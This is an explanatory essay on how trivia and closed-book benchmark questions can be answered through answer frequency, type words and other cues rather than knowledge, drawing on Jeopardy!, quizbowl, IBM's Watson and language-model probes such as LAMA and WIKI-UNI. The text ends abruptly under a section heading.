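# Why trivia questions are easier to answer than they look: likely answers, clues in the wording and guessing by association

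## What a quiz question asks and what a right answer is taken to show

A factoid question asks for a short fact, usually a name, place, title, date or number. Television quizzes, pub quizzes and school tournaments consist largely of such questions. Computer scientists also use large collections of them, at first to test question-answering programs and now mostly to test language models. These are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn to predict words from large amounts of text. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger argue in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* that a research leaderboard is in effect a trivia tournament, since both rank entrants by the questions they answer correctly. In both, people tend to take a right answer as a sign that the entrant knew the fact.

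A right answer sometimes shows less knowledge than it is taken to show. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) includes this question, slightly reworded here: in what genre did a system named after the American Callan Pinckney become a best-selling franchise of books and videos between the 1980s and the 2000s? The answer is fitness. A reader who has never heard of Pinckney or her exercises, Callanetics, still has a good chance of getting it right.

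Someone who remembers the Callanetics videos knows the answer. Someone who doesn't may infer it from partial knowledge of other matters, reasoning that a "system" is something people follow, that people in the 1980s bought videos to exercise by, and that a cook would more likely have sold recipes. A contestant with a second left may just guess, saying the first genre that goes with best-selling videos. All three earn the same point. Inferring and guessing differ in degree, since an inference rests mainly on reasons that bear on this particular question, and a guess mainly on what the answer usually is or what sounds right. Either can be a shortcut, a way to a right answer that does not use the knowledge or reasoning the setter meant to test.

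*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into a test for language models. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote four questions about each, two for each half of the fact. One example is "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" (Oasis), and the reverse question asks where Oasis first played. On their definition, a model knows a fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to each of the four questions are right. Separately, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, to see whether it had stored the fact at all. If a model failed that check but answered all four questions correctly after reasoning step by step, they classified the fact as "inference without encoding", which covers both multi-step reasoning and educated guessing.

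Asking in both directions is sensible because the likely bands and the likely venues are different, and a lucky guess at one does not help with the other. Someone could still pass by guessing if the fact is easy to guess both ways. Calderon and colleagues found few cases of inference without encoding, but they had tried to choose facts that nobody could easily guess, so their low figure does not apply to an ordinary quiz.

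### The formats

*Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, gives three contestants a clue phrased as a statement under a category heading, and penalizes wrong answers. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), an account of the computer IBM built to play the game, includes the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" (Nixon). Most clues also contain an answer type word, which indicates the kind of thing the contestant should name. For example, a chess clue whose answer is castling contains "this maneuver".

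Quizbowl is a competition for school and university teams. Its questions are several sentences long, and players may interrupt as soon as they have the answer. The paper *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a question that begins with a librettist who played a character asking for a glass of wine as his dying wish. It ends by asking for a Mozart opera "titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument". All the clues point to *The Magic Flute*, and they go from obscure to obvious.

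The questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions are open-ended, so the answerer has to produce an answer without a list to choose from. Joshi and colleagues gathered TriviaQA's 95,956 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One asks about a man who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. They point out that the last fact alone is enough to identify Brigham Young. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into a web search engine, such as "who plays red on orange is new black" (Kate Mulgrew). These queries contain fewer hints than quiz questions because the person searching usually doesn't know the answer, while a quiz setter starts from the answer and picks clues that lead to it.

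*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a probe that uses fill-in-the-blank sentences instead of questions. Given "Dante was born in ___", for example, the model has to supply "Florence". Petroni and colleagues define knowing a fact as predicting the missing word correctly, so their definition doesn't distinguish knowledge from a good guess.

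A multiple-choice question lists the right answer among wrong ones, which test writers call distractors, so it tests recognition more than recall. A multiple-choice version of the Boardwalk question would list Oasis with three other bands, and a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without step-by-step reasoning, correctly answered questions about 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored when they asked in the original direction and 74 per cent when they asked in reverse. In multiple choice, models did no worse on the reverse questions.

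### Marking the answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but open-ended ones are harder. The standard automatic method for open-ended questions is exact match. A program converts the answer and the reference answer to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the results are identical. This method does not match different names for the same person. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger cite a *Jeopardy!* clue about an author's riverboat days for which a research dataset lists only Mark Twain, so most automatic scoring would reject Samuel Clemens. The show's judges would accept either name. They once accepted "endoscope" when the question writer had expected a narrower term for the instrument.

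It is hard to say how much this strictness lowers scores, but the effect isn't trivial. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) restricted models to one accepted form of each answer. Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score, which gives credit for partly matching words, rose from 32.3 to 46.0 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from the restriction itself, since a model that can produce only accepted forms can make fewer kinds of mistake.

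In LAMA, a model ranks about 21,000 words to fill a blank and scores only if the right one comes first, a measure known as precision at one. The language model BERT-large got no credit for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti because it ranked Rome first and Florence, the correct city, a very close second.

Recent tests mostly use another language model to mark answers. It is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and judges whether the response agrees with the reference answer. The judge that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used for *The FACTS Leaderboard* labels each response correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. The labels can be finer when a question has several valid answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), for example, separates complete, partial and failed recall. Calderon and colleagues compared judges from two companies and found that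 they agreed 98.2 per cent of the time. Two models can make the same mistake, though short names and dates leave little room for one.

A better judge accepts right answers that a program marks wrong, but it still can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge, because the answer looks the same either way.

### Closed-book scores as a measure of knowledge

Question-answering programs used to either receive a passage containing the answer or search for one. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, removed the documents and called the task closed-book question answering, after exams for which students have to memorise everything. They used T5, a Google language model that had learned by restoring words missing from web text. They trained it further on question-and-answer pairs from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, then asked it new questions.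 A model can learn from that extra training which answers a quiz favours, as well as the form an answer should take.

Larger models scored higher. On TriviaQA's test questions, the smallest model, with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), scored 29.1 per cent, and the largest, with 11 billion, scored 50.1 per cent. Extra training at filling in names and dates removed from Wikipedia sentences raised the largest model's score to 60.5 per cent. The corresponding scores on Natural Questions were 25.9, 32.6 and 34.8 per cent. The largest models beat most of the programs of the time that could look things up, and it seemed natural to treat the score as a measure of how much a model had stored.

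Roberts and colleagues also checked by hand 150 answers to Natural Questions that exact match had marked wrong. Only 62 per cent were really wrong. In 20 cases the phrasing differed, in another 20 the dataset lacked a valid answer, and 17 questions had no answer without more context. Correcting for all this raised the score from the mid-thirties to 57.8, so the benchmark had greatly understated what the model could answer. The check did not test whether the benchmark also overstated what the model knew. However, Roberts and colleagues observed that the model invents realistic-looking answers when it is unsure. Some of these will happen to be right. They also remarked that their tasks "mainly measure 'trivia'-style knowledge", and wanted to go on to questions that require reasoning.

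Researchers have continued to use this measure on newer models. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that accuracy on Natural Questions also rises with model size. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the tests to tell them apart, and offers SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 harder questions, as a replacement. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) provides a cleaned version with 1,000 questions and argues that short closed-book questions isolate a model's stored knowledge from external aids. Such questions do exclude external aids, but a model can still guess without them.

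Cheng and colleagues took some steps against guessing in their closed-book test of 2,104 questions. They excluded yes-or-no answers because a model can guess them, and kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed, which probably removed many other easy guesses. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in December 2025, at 76.4 per cent.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they would not absorb facts. One with 3 billion parameters scored 3.8 per cent on LAMA, while its counterpart trained on ordinary text scored 40.3 per cent. The higher score evidently depends on something the model learned about particular names. This could be facts, but it could equally be how common the names are and which ones tend to appear together, since anonymising the text would remove that information too. A right answer from a model trained on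 most of Wikipedia may also mean something different from the same answer given by a person.

### Prior and cues

A single formula covers most of the ways to reach an answer without knowing it:

P(a | q) ∝ P(a) × P(c₁ | a) × P(c₂ | a) × … × P(cₙ | a)

q is the question and a is one possible answer. The left-hand side is the probability that a is right, given the question. P(a), the answer prior, is how probable a is before anyone has read the question. The c's are cues, words or features of the question that make some answers more probable than others, and P(c | a) is the chance that a question with the answer a would contain that cue. For Nixon and "pardoned", it is the chance that a setter who wants the answer Nixon will mention a pardon. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One works out the right-hand side for every candidate and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities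 add up to one. Statisticians call this method naive Bayes.

With invented numbers, and only three genres to choose from, the Pinckney question works out like this:

| Genre | Prior | Chance of "system" | Chance of "video" | Product | Probability after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.0300 | 77% |
| Self-help | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0080 | 21% |
| Cookery | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 2% |

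Fitness starts as the least likely genre and two ordinary words make it the clear favourite. Pinckney's name plays no part.

The formula is called "naive" because it multiplies the probabilities for each cue, which is correct only if the cues are independent once the answer is fixed. A fitness question containing "system" would then be no more likely than any other fitness question to contain "video". Real cues overlap. If the setter had written "system or method", and "method" fitted each genre exactly as well as "system", the formula would count "method" as new evidence and raise the probability of fitness from 77 to 85 per cent, although the reader would have learned nothing new. Overlapping cues therefore tend to make the formula too confident, even when it picks the right answer.

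This form of the formula also leaves out how the cues relate to one another. In the clue about the 1974 pardon, "pardoned" and the date point to Gerald Ford, who granted the pardon, about as strongly as to Nixon, who received it, so someone who answers by cues alone can name the wrong president. Ferrucci and colleagues describe this problem in Watson. Given the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", the parts of Watson that match words score the two men almost equally, and only a comparison of grammatical and logical structure favours Nixon.

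### How many answers are really in play

The answer space is the set of answers that could be correct for a given kind of question. Its plain size can mislead, because a setter may use a few of its members constantly and the rest hardly ever. Entropy takes this into account:

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

H is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign changed. It is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of answers.

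If a setter is equally likely to pick any of eight composers, H is 3 bits and the effective number is 2³ = 8. If Mozart is the answer to half the questions and the other seven composers split the rest equally, H falls to about 2.4 bits and the effective number to 5.3. The same calculation can be applied to the probabilities after reading a question. In the Pinckney example, the effective number of genres drops from 2.9 to 1.8.

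The effective number describes the whole spread of answers, not how often the best guess is right. A contestant who says "Mozart" every time will be right on half the questions, far more often than one in 5.3. Petroni and colleagues scored such a guesser on LAMA. For each relation, such as place of birth, it ignores the subject of the sentence and always gives the words that are most often correct in the test data. Because its guesses are chosen using the test answers, its score is an upper limit for anyone who relies on the prior alone.

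On the largest part of LAMA, about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, the guesser, which takes no account of the subject of the sentence, scored 22.0 per cent and BERT-large scored 32.3. The gap depended heavily on the type of relation. Where each subject has its own answer, as countries have capitals, the guesser scored 1.8 per cent and BERT-large 74.5. Where a subject can have several answers and an answer can fit several subjects, the guesser scored 22.0 per cent and BERT-large only 24.3.

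## A small set of answers comes up again and again

Always giving the most common answer scored 22 per cent on LAMA because the same answers recur often in it. Quiz answers recur too, for practical reasons. A setter needs an answer that a good part of the audience has heard of. In quizbowl, a question that no one can answer "goes dead", and Rodriguez and colleagues report that players consider this the writer's failure. The clues must fit only one answer, which should be short enough to say aloud and easy for a judge to recognise. Countries, cities, famous people and well-known books meet these conditions, so setters use them repeatedly.

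A question can be hard even when its answer is familiar. In *Crosswords, Quiz Shows, and the Geometry of Question-Asking*, Boyce-Jacino and DeDeo distinguish a clue's opacity (how indirectly it hints at the answer) from the answer's obscurity (how rare it is). A setter can therefore keep the answer and change the clue. Australia was the answer to one *Jeopardy!* clue about the driest continent after Antarctica and to another about the country from which the crawl stroke reached England in 1902.

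### Counting the answers

While building Watson, IBM's researchers checked how many quiz answers had their own Wikipedia article. Chu-Carroll and Fan report in *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering* that all but 5.3 per cent of the *Jeopardy!* answers they examined were Wikipedia titles. Many of the exceptions were combinations, such as "Red, White & Blue", or phrases, such as "make a scarecrow". In questions from TREC, a series of public evaluations for search and question-answering programs, 12.6 per cent of answers were not titles, but this fell to 2 per cent when the researchers left out numbers.

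Wikipedia's titles are still a very long list of candidates, since English Wikipedia covers about six million things. The titles also include words like "are" and "raised", which are hardly ever quiz answers. Chu-Carroll and Fan got a better list from Wikipedia's links, because editors tend to link the people, places and things that matter in a passage. In a passage about Neapolitan pizza, "Mount Vesuvius" and "water buffalo" are linked but "raised" is not. When the program treated every Wikipedia title in the passages it found as a possible answer, it collected about 274 candidates per *Jeopardy!* question, and the right answer was among them 65.5 per cent of the time. Keeping only the linked phrases and a few related names cut the list to 94 candidates, which included the right answer 64.8 per cent of the time.

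Quizbowl has far fewer answers than Wikipedia has entries. The collection that Rodriguez and colleagues assembled has about 113,000 training questions and some 25,000 different answers, an average of 4.5 questions per answer. The questions are spread very unevenly. Japan is the answer about 100 times, while nearly half the answers occur only once and together account for little more than a tenth of the questions. If all 25,000 answers were equally likely, the entropy would be 14.6 bits, compared with 22.5 bits for six million equally likely Wikipedia entries. Because the spread is uneven, the true figure for quizbowl is lower. Earlier quizbowl programs had an easier task because their designers kept only questions about the 1,000 or so most common answers, which limits the entropy to about 10 bits.

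The many one-off answers are partly deliberate. Question writers like to introduce topics that players can learn from, and the Academic Competition Federation, which runs quizbowl tournaments, tells them to vary the periods and kinds of work they ask about. One odd-looking result is that electromagnetism, a staple of physics courses, had been the answer to just one question in the collection.

Fans have transcribed thousands of *Jeopardy!* episodes in an online archive. Slate's *I'll Take Jeopardy! Trivia for $200, Alex* (2011) counted 197,736 answers from the first two rounds of the game. Australia came first, appearing 208 times. The 23 most common answers were all places, and George Washington was 24th. Fox News' *Jeopardy's Top 10 Most Common Categories* lists China first, with one more appearance than Australia, and the next eight answers are also places.

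No answer in Slate's count came up more than 208 times, so a contestant who had memorised only the 100 most common answers would have known the answer to less than 10.5 per cent of the clues. The same calculation sets no useful limit for the top 1,000.

### Studying what comes up

Contestants use such counts to decide what to learn. If S is the set of topics a contestant has studied, the chance that the next answer is one of them is the sum of their answer priors:

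P(next answer is in S) = Σ P(a), over every a in S

A contestant who has time to study only a fixed number of topics does best to choose the most common ones. Roger Craig, a data scientist who broke the show's one-day record in 2010 by winning $77,000, took a similar view. In an interview for Trivia Hall of Fame's *Secret Stuff*, he said that contestants should care about the chance that they have studied a topic, given that it has come up. They shouldn't worry about the chance that a topic will come up after they have studied it, which is always low.

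Craig told the newsletter Every that he had downloaded the archive, grouped the clues by topic with text-mining software and marked which ones he could answer. He then studied his weak topics, including European royalty, with flashcard software that brings a card back when the learner is likely to forget it. While practising, he noticed that Danish kings had alternated between the names Christian and Frederick for 400 years, which leaves anyone who knows the pattern only two names to choose from. The subject later came up in Final Jeopardy, the last and often decisive clue of a game.

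A category can also narrow the list of possible answers before the clue appears. The last category in Craig's record game was "Literary and Movie Title Objects". He could start running through candidates straight away, because few titles "fit the bill" as both a famous book and a famous film. The answer was *The Bridge on the River Kwai*.

Other people have published counts of common answers. Time magazine analyzed more than 216,000 clues and advised readers to study the Euphrates before the Tigris and the Thames before the Seine. It also noted that Bill Gates is the answer more often than Steve Jobs. National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), which writes quizbowl questions, sells lists of the topics it has asked about most. Its *Frequency Lists* include 3,581 topics in literature alone, though NAQT warns that none of them is sure to come up again.

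Studying this way mostly produces knowledge, not guesses, because someone who reads about Edgar Allan Poe because he comes up often learns about him. The knowledge may be thin, though. QBWiki's *Frequency list*, a page written for quizbowl players, cautions that the lists may lead people to memorise pairs of clues and answers instead of learning a subject.

The gains can also be modest. Zach Gozlan, a data analyst who prepared for *Jeopardy!* much as Craig had, found that Poe was the most common answer in literature, with 109 appearances, followed by Agatha Christie with 72. The last entry on his list of about fifty had 37, so each further topic helped less. He kept score while watching 74 episodes. His median share of right answers rose from 60.7 per cent in the first half to 63.3 per cent in the second, and the number of episodes in which he scored below 60 per cent fell from 17 to 6. He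 was also studying in ordinary ways, and nobody measured what he would have scored without the lists.

Gozlan lost his game. One clue he missed was about the Eisenhower jacket, which, as far as he knew, had come up in only one earlier episode. He had made a card for Eisenhower, but he built it from frequent clues, so it was bound to leave the jacket out. He also points out that the most common answers tend to belong to the easier, lower-value clues.

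### Evening out the answers

A language model can favour common answers without anyone giving it a list. BERT-large had beaten the guesser on LAMA by about ten points, but that doesn't show how much of BERT's own score came from the same kind of guessing. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) investigated this with a second test, WIKI-UNI, on which guessing the most common answer scores almost nothing.

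For each of LAMA's 41 relations, they sampled 50,000 facts from Wikidata and kept those whose answers were single words in the model's vocabulary. Within each relation, they counted the facts for each answer and took the median count. They dropped every answer with fewer facts than the median and randomly removed facts from the others until they matched it. If the median for place of birth were 20, for example, London would keep 20 of its births and a town with 12 would be dropped. This left about 70,000 facts, with every answer equally common within its relation.

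| Average over the relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the commonest answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions covered by the five commonest answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| BERT's predictions taken up by its favourite answer | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| BERT's predictions taken up by its five favourites | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT's precision | 30.4% | 16.5% |

On WIKI-UNI, BERT-large kept giving the same answers most often, whereas a model that recalled each fact separately would have spread its answers much more evenly. For more than half the relations, the correlation between how often it gave each answer on LAMA and on WIKI-UNI was above 0.8. Even on LAMA, its most frequent answers made up a larger share of its predictions than the most common correct answers did of the facts. RoBERTa-large, a similar model, showed the same pattern, and its precision fell from 23.7 to 13.6 per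 cent.

The drop in precision may have a second cause. LAMA's facts come from a collection that matches Wikidata entries to sentences in Wikipedia, which BERT was trained on. WIKI-UNI's facts come directly from Wikidata, so some may concern people and places that rarely or never appeared in BERT's training text. The unchanged predictions are therefore better evidence of guessing than the lower score is. BERT's 16.5 per cent on WIKI-UNI is still nearly ten times what the best fixed guess would score, so it was not only guessing.

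To find out where the favourites came from, Cao and colleagues hid the subject of the sentence. "Steve Jobs was born in ___" became "___ was born in ___", and they recorded how probable BERT considered each word for the second blank. With no person named, BERT could use only the wording, so these probabilities were in effect its answer prior. For more than half the relations, they correlated above 0.6 with BERT's predictions for the complete WIKI-UNI sentences. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the wording supplies a set of likely answers and the subject has a moderate influence on the choice. The correlation was low for a minority of relations, mainly because the subject helped to indicate the type of answer wanted.

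The hidden-subject test also casts doubt on a series of apparent improvements. Other researchers had raised BERT's score on LAMA by rewording the sentences. Handwritten sentences gave 30.4 per cent, wordings mined from text gave 39.5, and wordings found by an automatic search gave 40.4. It seemed that a better sentence could bring out knowledge that a clumsy one missed. Cao and colleagues compared the prior that each kind of wording produced with the actual spread of answers in LAMA, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

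D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log (P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence between P and Q, two sets of probabilities for the same answers, is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. It was 12.3 for the handwritten sentences, 10.4 for the mined ones and 10.3 for those from the automatic search, so the wordings that scored higher also had priors closer to LAMA's answers.

Some of the highest-scoring sentences express the wrong relation. For the city where someone worked, "x was born in y" scored 40 per cent, while "x used to work in y" scored only 11. The guesses from the sentence about birth happened to be closer to LAMA's list of workplaces, with a divergence of 2.2 instead of 19.1.

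But a matching prior doesn't explain every improvement. The handwritten sentence for citizenship, "x is y citizen", scored zero, while "x returned to y" scored 43.6 per cent. Its blank fits "French", but the answer in LAMA is "France", so BERT could have scored zero with the handwritten sentence even if it had stored everyone's citizenship.

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues supports this explanation. They placed ten solved examples, none containing the answer, before each question. Precision on citizenship rose by 43 points, and every answer that changed from wrong to right also changed type. Across all relations, precision rose from 30.4 to 36.2 per cent. But when the researchers ranked the right answer only against others of its own type, such as other cities, its position improved in 33 per cent of cases and worsened in 31 per cent. The examples led BERT to give the right type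 of answer but were almost no help in choosing among answers of that type.

Adding a passage of text could improve the choice of answer. When Cao and colleagues put a retrieved paragraph before the question, precision rose from 34.8 to 64.1 per cent if the paragraph contained the answer. If it did not, precision fell slightly, from 25.4 to 23.3 per cent.

### Favourite answers in newer models

The models behind today's chatbots generate text rather than fill in blanks, and they know far more than BERT, but they also have favourite answers. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one word. Any tree would have been correct, so the replies show what the models prefer when the question doesn't point to a particular answer. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees named. In 28 of the categories, one answer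 made up at least 80 per cent of replies, and in the median category the favourite's share was 58 per cent. When models avoided the favourite, they often agreed on the runner-up. For example, mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup.

People also tend to think of the same examples, but they agree with each other less than the models do. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human data.

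Word frequency alone does not explain the favourites. Potato is a more frequent word than carrot, yet the models named it as a vegetable in only 4 of 828 answers. The most frequent word among the answers to a prompt was the favourite in just 14 of the 96 categories. If the models had chosen among those answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have had an average share of 12 per cent instead of 63. Parikh also compared versions of open models saved at different points in training and found that the largest move towards the shared favourites came with supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples of good replies.

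These results show which answers models prefer, not how accurately they answer questions. A model that says "oak" when asked for any tree may still say "yew" when a clue mentions English longbows. Parikh's prompts contain no such clues, so they cannot show how often a preference overrides a clue.

*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles that, like *Jeopardy!* and quizbowl questions, contain clues. Each puzzle gives three clues to a single word. The models' accuracy was more closely related to the frequency of the answer than to any other property tested, with a correlation of 0.45, and had little relation to the frequency of the rarest clue word. This pattern would appear if the models favoured common answers regardless of the clues, but also if they knew more about common words. Separating the two explanations would take puzzles balanced the way Cao and colleagues balanced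 WIKI-UNI.

### How far the commonest answer gets

How useful a fixed guess is depends on how much the guesser already knows about the kind of answer required. The *Jeopardy!* figures below come from Slate's count and its follow-up, *What's the most money you can win on Jeopardy!?* (2011).

| What the guesser knows | Commonest answer | Share of questions it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| It is a quizbowl question | Japan | 0.1% |
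| It is a *Jeopardy!* clue | Australia | 0.1% |
| The category is "Science" | Gravity | 1.6% |
| The category is "Literature" | *Don Quixote* | 1.7% |
| The category is "Bodies of Water" | Lake Victoria | 2.2% |
| The clue asks for a "Louisiana city" | New Orleans | 95% |

Even when the category heading is known, so many answers are possible that the best guess is right only about one time in fifty. "Louisiana city" is an extreme case, in which a word in the clue that names the type of answer rules out most of the alternatives. Knowing which answers are common explains very little of a good score on open-ended questions. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) reports such a score, with a small model correctly answering 65 per cent of *Jeopardy!* clues broadcast after its training.

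A prior based on past questions also doesn't help with a new answer. In Rodriguez and colleagues' quizbowl data, 17.9 per cent of the test questions had answers that never appeared in the training questions, so a program that could only repeat old answers was certain to get them wrong. Their programs were also much less accurate on answers with seven or fewer training questions, which made up at least half the test. Rare answers have a lower prior and also give the programs less to learn from, and either could explain the errors.

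When the correct answer is unusual, the prior favors a wrong one. New Orleans was the answer to 18 of the 19 "Louisiana city" clues, and Baton Rouge was the answer to the other. By the formula for combining a prior with cues, a contestant should say Baton Rouge only if the rest of the clue is more than 18 times as likely to appear in a question about Baton Rouge as in one about New Orleans. A mention of the state capitol would be enough for a contestant who knows it is in Baton Rouge, but one who doesn't know that will wrongly say New Orleans.

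## How the wording of a question narrows the answer

Most quiz questions contain words, such as "Louisiana city", that rule out wrong answers even for a reader who doesn't know the fact the setter had in mind.

### Type words

An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on Watson uses the clue "Mozart's last and perhaps most powerful symphony shares its name with this planet". The answer is Jupiter. There are only eight planets, so someone who knows nothing about Mozart has a one-in-eight chance of guessing it, and a better one after discarding Earth and Uranus as unlikely names for a symphony. The lecture explains that the answer type word, here "planet", is the one the answer can replace to complete the sentence.

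A type word is an extreme kind of cue in the formula that combines a prior with cues. A setter who wants the answer "Danube" will almost never write "this planet", so the word "planet" multiplies the probability of the Danube, and of nearly every other answer, by a number close to zero.

Ferrucci and colleagues searched a random sample of 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues for words that show what type of answer is wanted. The most common were "he", "country", "city", "man" and "film". About 12 per cent of the clues had no such word and either used "it" or "this" or didn't refer to the answer at all. One of these, in the category "Decorating", is about a kind of embroidery that sounds "harsh" (crewel).

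The 200 most common type words covered less than half of the *Jeopardy!* clues. Chu-Carroll and Fan found that the top 200 covered nearly 80 per cent of questions in the older TREC evaluations, where a typical question asks for the capital of Japan. They suspected that the greater variety of type words in *Jeopardy!* was one reason a program built for TREC did badly on the quiz show. Its list of candidates included the right answer for 72.1 per cent of TREC questions but only 39.3 per cent of *Jeopardy!* clues. Its designers had given it a fixed set of types, but *Jeopardy!* writers use type words like "redhead", "neo-noir" and "Ford model". Such words help a human guesser, because there are far fewer famous Ford models than famous cities.

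IBM's papers give different counts of the distinct type words in 20,000 clues. Ferrucci and colleagues report 2,500. Chu-Carroll and Fan report 5,000, as do Welty, Murdock and colleagues (2012) in *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing*. None of them explains the difference. The later papers may have counted "Ford model" separately from "model", but that is only a guess. The list was far from complete by either count. When Welty and colleagues looked at further clues, about one in eight had a type word that was not on it.

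### Evidence instead of a filter

A program can use a type word as a filter. If the word is "country", the program considers only countries. Watson's designers began this way, with a recogniser for over 100 types, but those types covered less than half of the clues. Even for the clues they covered, the program had to match the word in the clue to one of its types and label the right answer with the same type. Welty and colleagues estimated that each step worked about 70 per cent of the time, so both worked for just under half of these clues (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). When either step failed, the filter removed the right answer, however well it fitted the rest of the clue.

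Watson's developers changed the order so that it first collected candidates of any type, then judged how well each one fitted the type word. More than ten scorers rated the fit from −1 (evidence against) to 1 (evidence for). One looked for the type word in the first sentence of the candidate's Wikipedia article. Another checked whether articles about a person mostly use "he" or "she". A third had complete lists for 50 types, such as countries and US presidents, and gave a negative score to anything missing from the relevant list.

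A negative type score lowered a candidate's chances without eliminating it, because Watson combined the type scores with over 100 other kinds of evidence, using weights it had learned from about 3,000 earlier clues. Welty and colleagues point out that Gondor, a kingdom in *The Lord of the Rings*, could be the answer to a clue asking for a country, even though it isn't on any list of countries.

They compared four versions on 3,500 past clues, both in the full system and in a basic one that otherwise used only its search results.

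| Use of the type word | Basic Watson | Full Watson |
|---|---|---|
| No type scoring | 50.0% | 65.5% |
| Original recogniser as a filter | 45.9% | 55.3% |
| Original recogniser as evidence | 53.8% | 67.9% |
| All the type scorers as evidence | 58.5% | 70.4% |

The full system lost ten points when it used the same recogniser as a filter and gained more than two when it used it as evidence. With the complete set of scorers, it gained nearly five. That gain may seem small for such an informative word because the version without type scoring still used the type word as a search term. Some of the other evidence also overlapped with type scoring. For example, one scorer counted how often a candidate occurred in text near words from the clue, including the type word.

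### Pronouns, nationalities and dates

"He" was the most common type word in the IBM sample and "she" came seventh. If setters ask about men more often than women, "she" rules out more people than "he" does. Jack Izzo, a former contestant, gives an example in Popular Science's *5 ways to get better at trivia, according to a Jeopardy! contestant*. The category was the American Revolutionary era, and "she" had been disowned by the Quakers for marrying an upholsterer in 1773 and had later taken over his business. Izzo reasoned from the pronoun and the period that only a few women were famous enough to be the answer. He thought of Martha Washington, Abigail Adams and Dolley Madison, but could not connect any of them with upholstery, and got it wrong. The answer was Betsy Ross, who supposedly designed the American flag.

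Grammatical number can also help. Ferrucci and colleagues cite a clue that begins "They're the two states" and describes them as the ones a driver might be re-entering on crossing Florida's northern border. Anyone who can picture the map then knows to name both Georgia and Alabama instead of stopping at one. By itself, the number helps little, since 50 states make 1,225 possible pairs.

A nationality in the question often distinguishes between people known for the same thing. Izzo says that the answer to a question mentioning a "Russian duelist" is almost always Alexander Pushkin, whereas "duelist" alone could equally mean Alexander Hamilton or Aaron Burr. The full phrase also fits another poet, Mikhail Lermontov, who died in a duel in 1841, so a contestant who says Pushkin is also relying on Pushkin being more famous.

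A date rules out everyone who lived at the wrong time. One of Chu-Carroll and Fan's examples is a question about a country singer who went to prison for robbery and received a pardon from Ronald Reagan in 1972. The year excludes every singer who was still a child then. Reagan was governor of California in 1972, so the year also keeps readers from placing the pardon in his presidency in the 1980s, as they otherwise might. The answer is Merle Haggard, a Californian.

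### A clue in bits

Bits make it possible to compare these cues. If a cue reduces the number of equally likely answers, the information it supplies is

bits = log₂(answers before ÷ answers after)

Quizbowl has roughly 25,000 possible answers, so identifying the right one takes 14.6 bits of information if all are equally likely. A question that asks for a "planet" narrows them to eight. That one word supplies log₂(25,000 ÷ 8), or 11.6 bits, which is about four-fifths of the information needed, and leaves 3 bits.

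Most words that name the type of answer narrow it less, and question writers add other clues to them. For example, a question might begin "This 19th-century Russian composer". The shares in the table are invented.

| Cue | Share of answers it keeps | Answers left | Bits supplied | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25,000 | – | 14.6 |
| "composer" | 1 in 125 | 200 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
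| "Russian" | 1 in 10 | 20 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| "19th-century" | 1 in 2 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The list is down to ten names before the clue mentions a single work or event. Each share in the table applies to the answers left by the row above, so no information is counted twice. The century adds only one bit because few famous Russian composers lived before 1800, so "Russian" has already removed most of the earlier composers. If the century came before the nationality, it could add more and the nationality less, but the total would be the same.

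If setters favour one of the ten, such as Tchaikovsky, the remaining uncertainty is below 3.3 bits.

### Category titles and their rules

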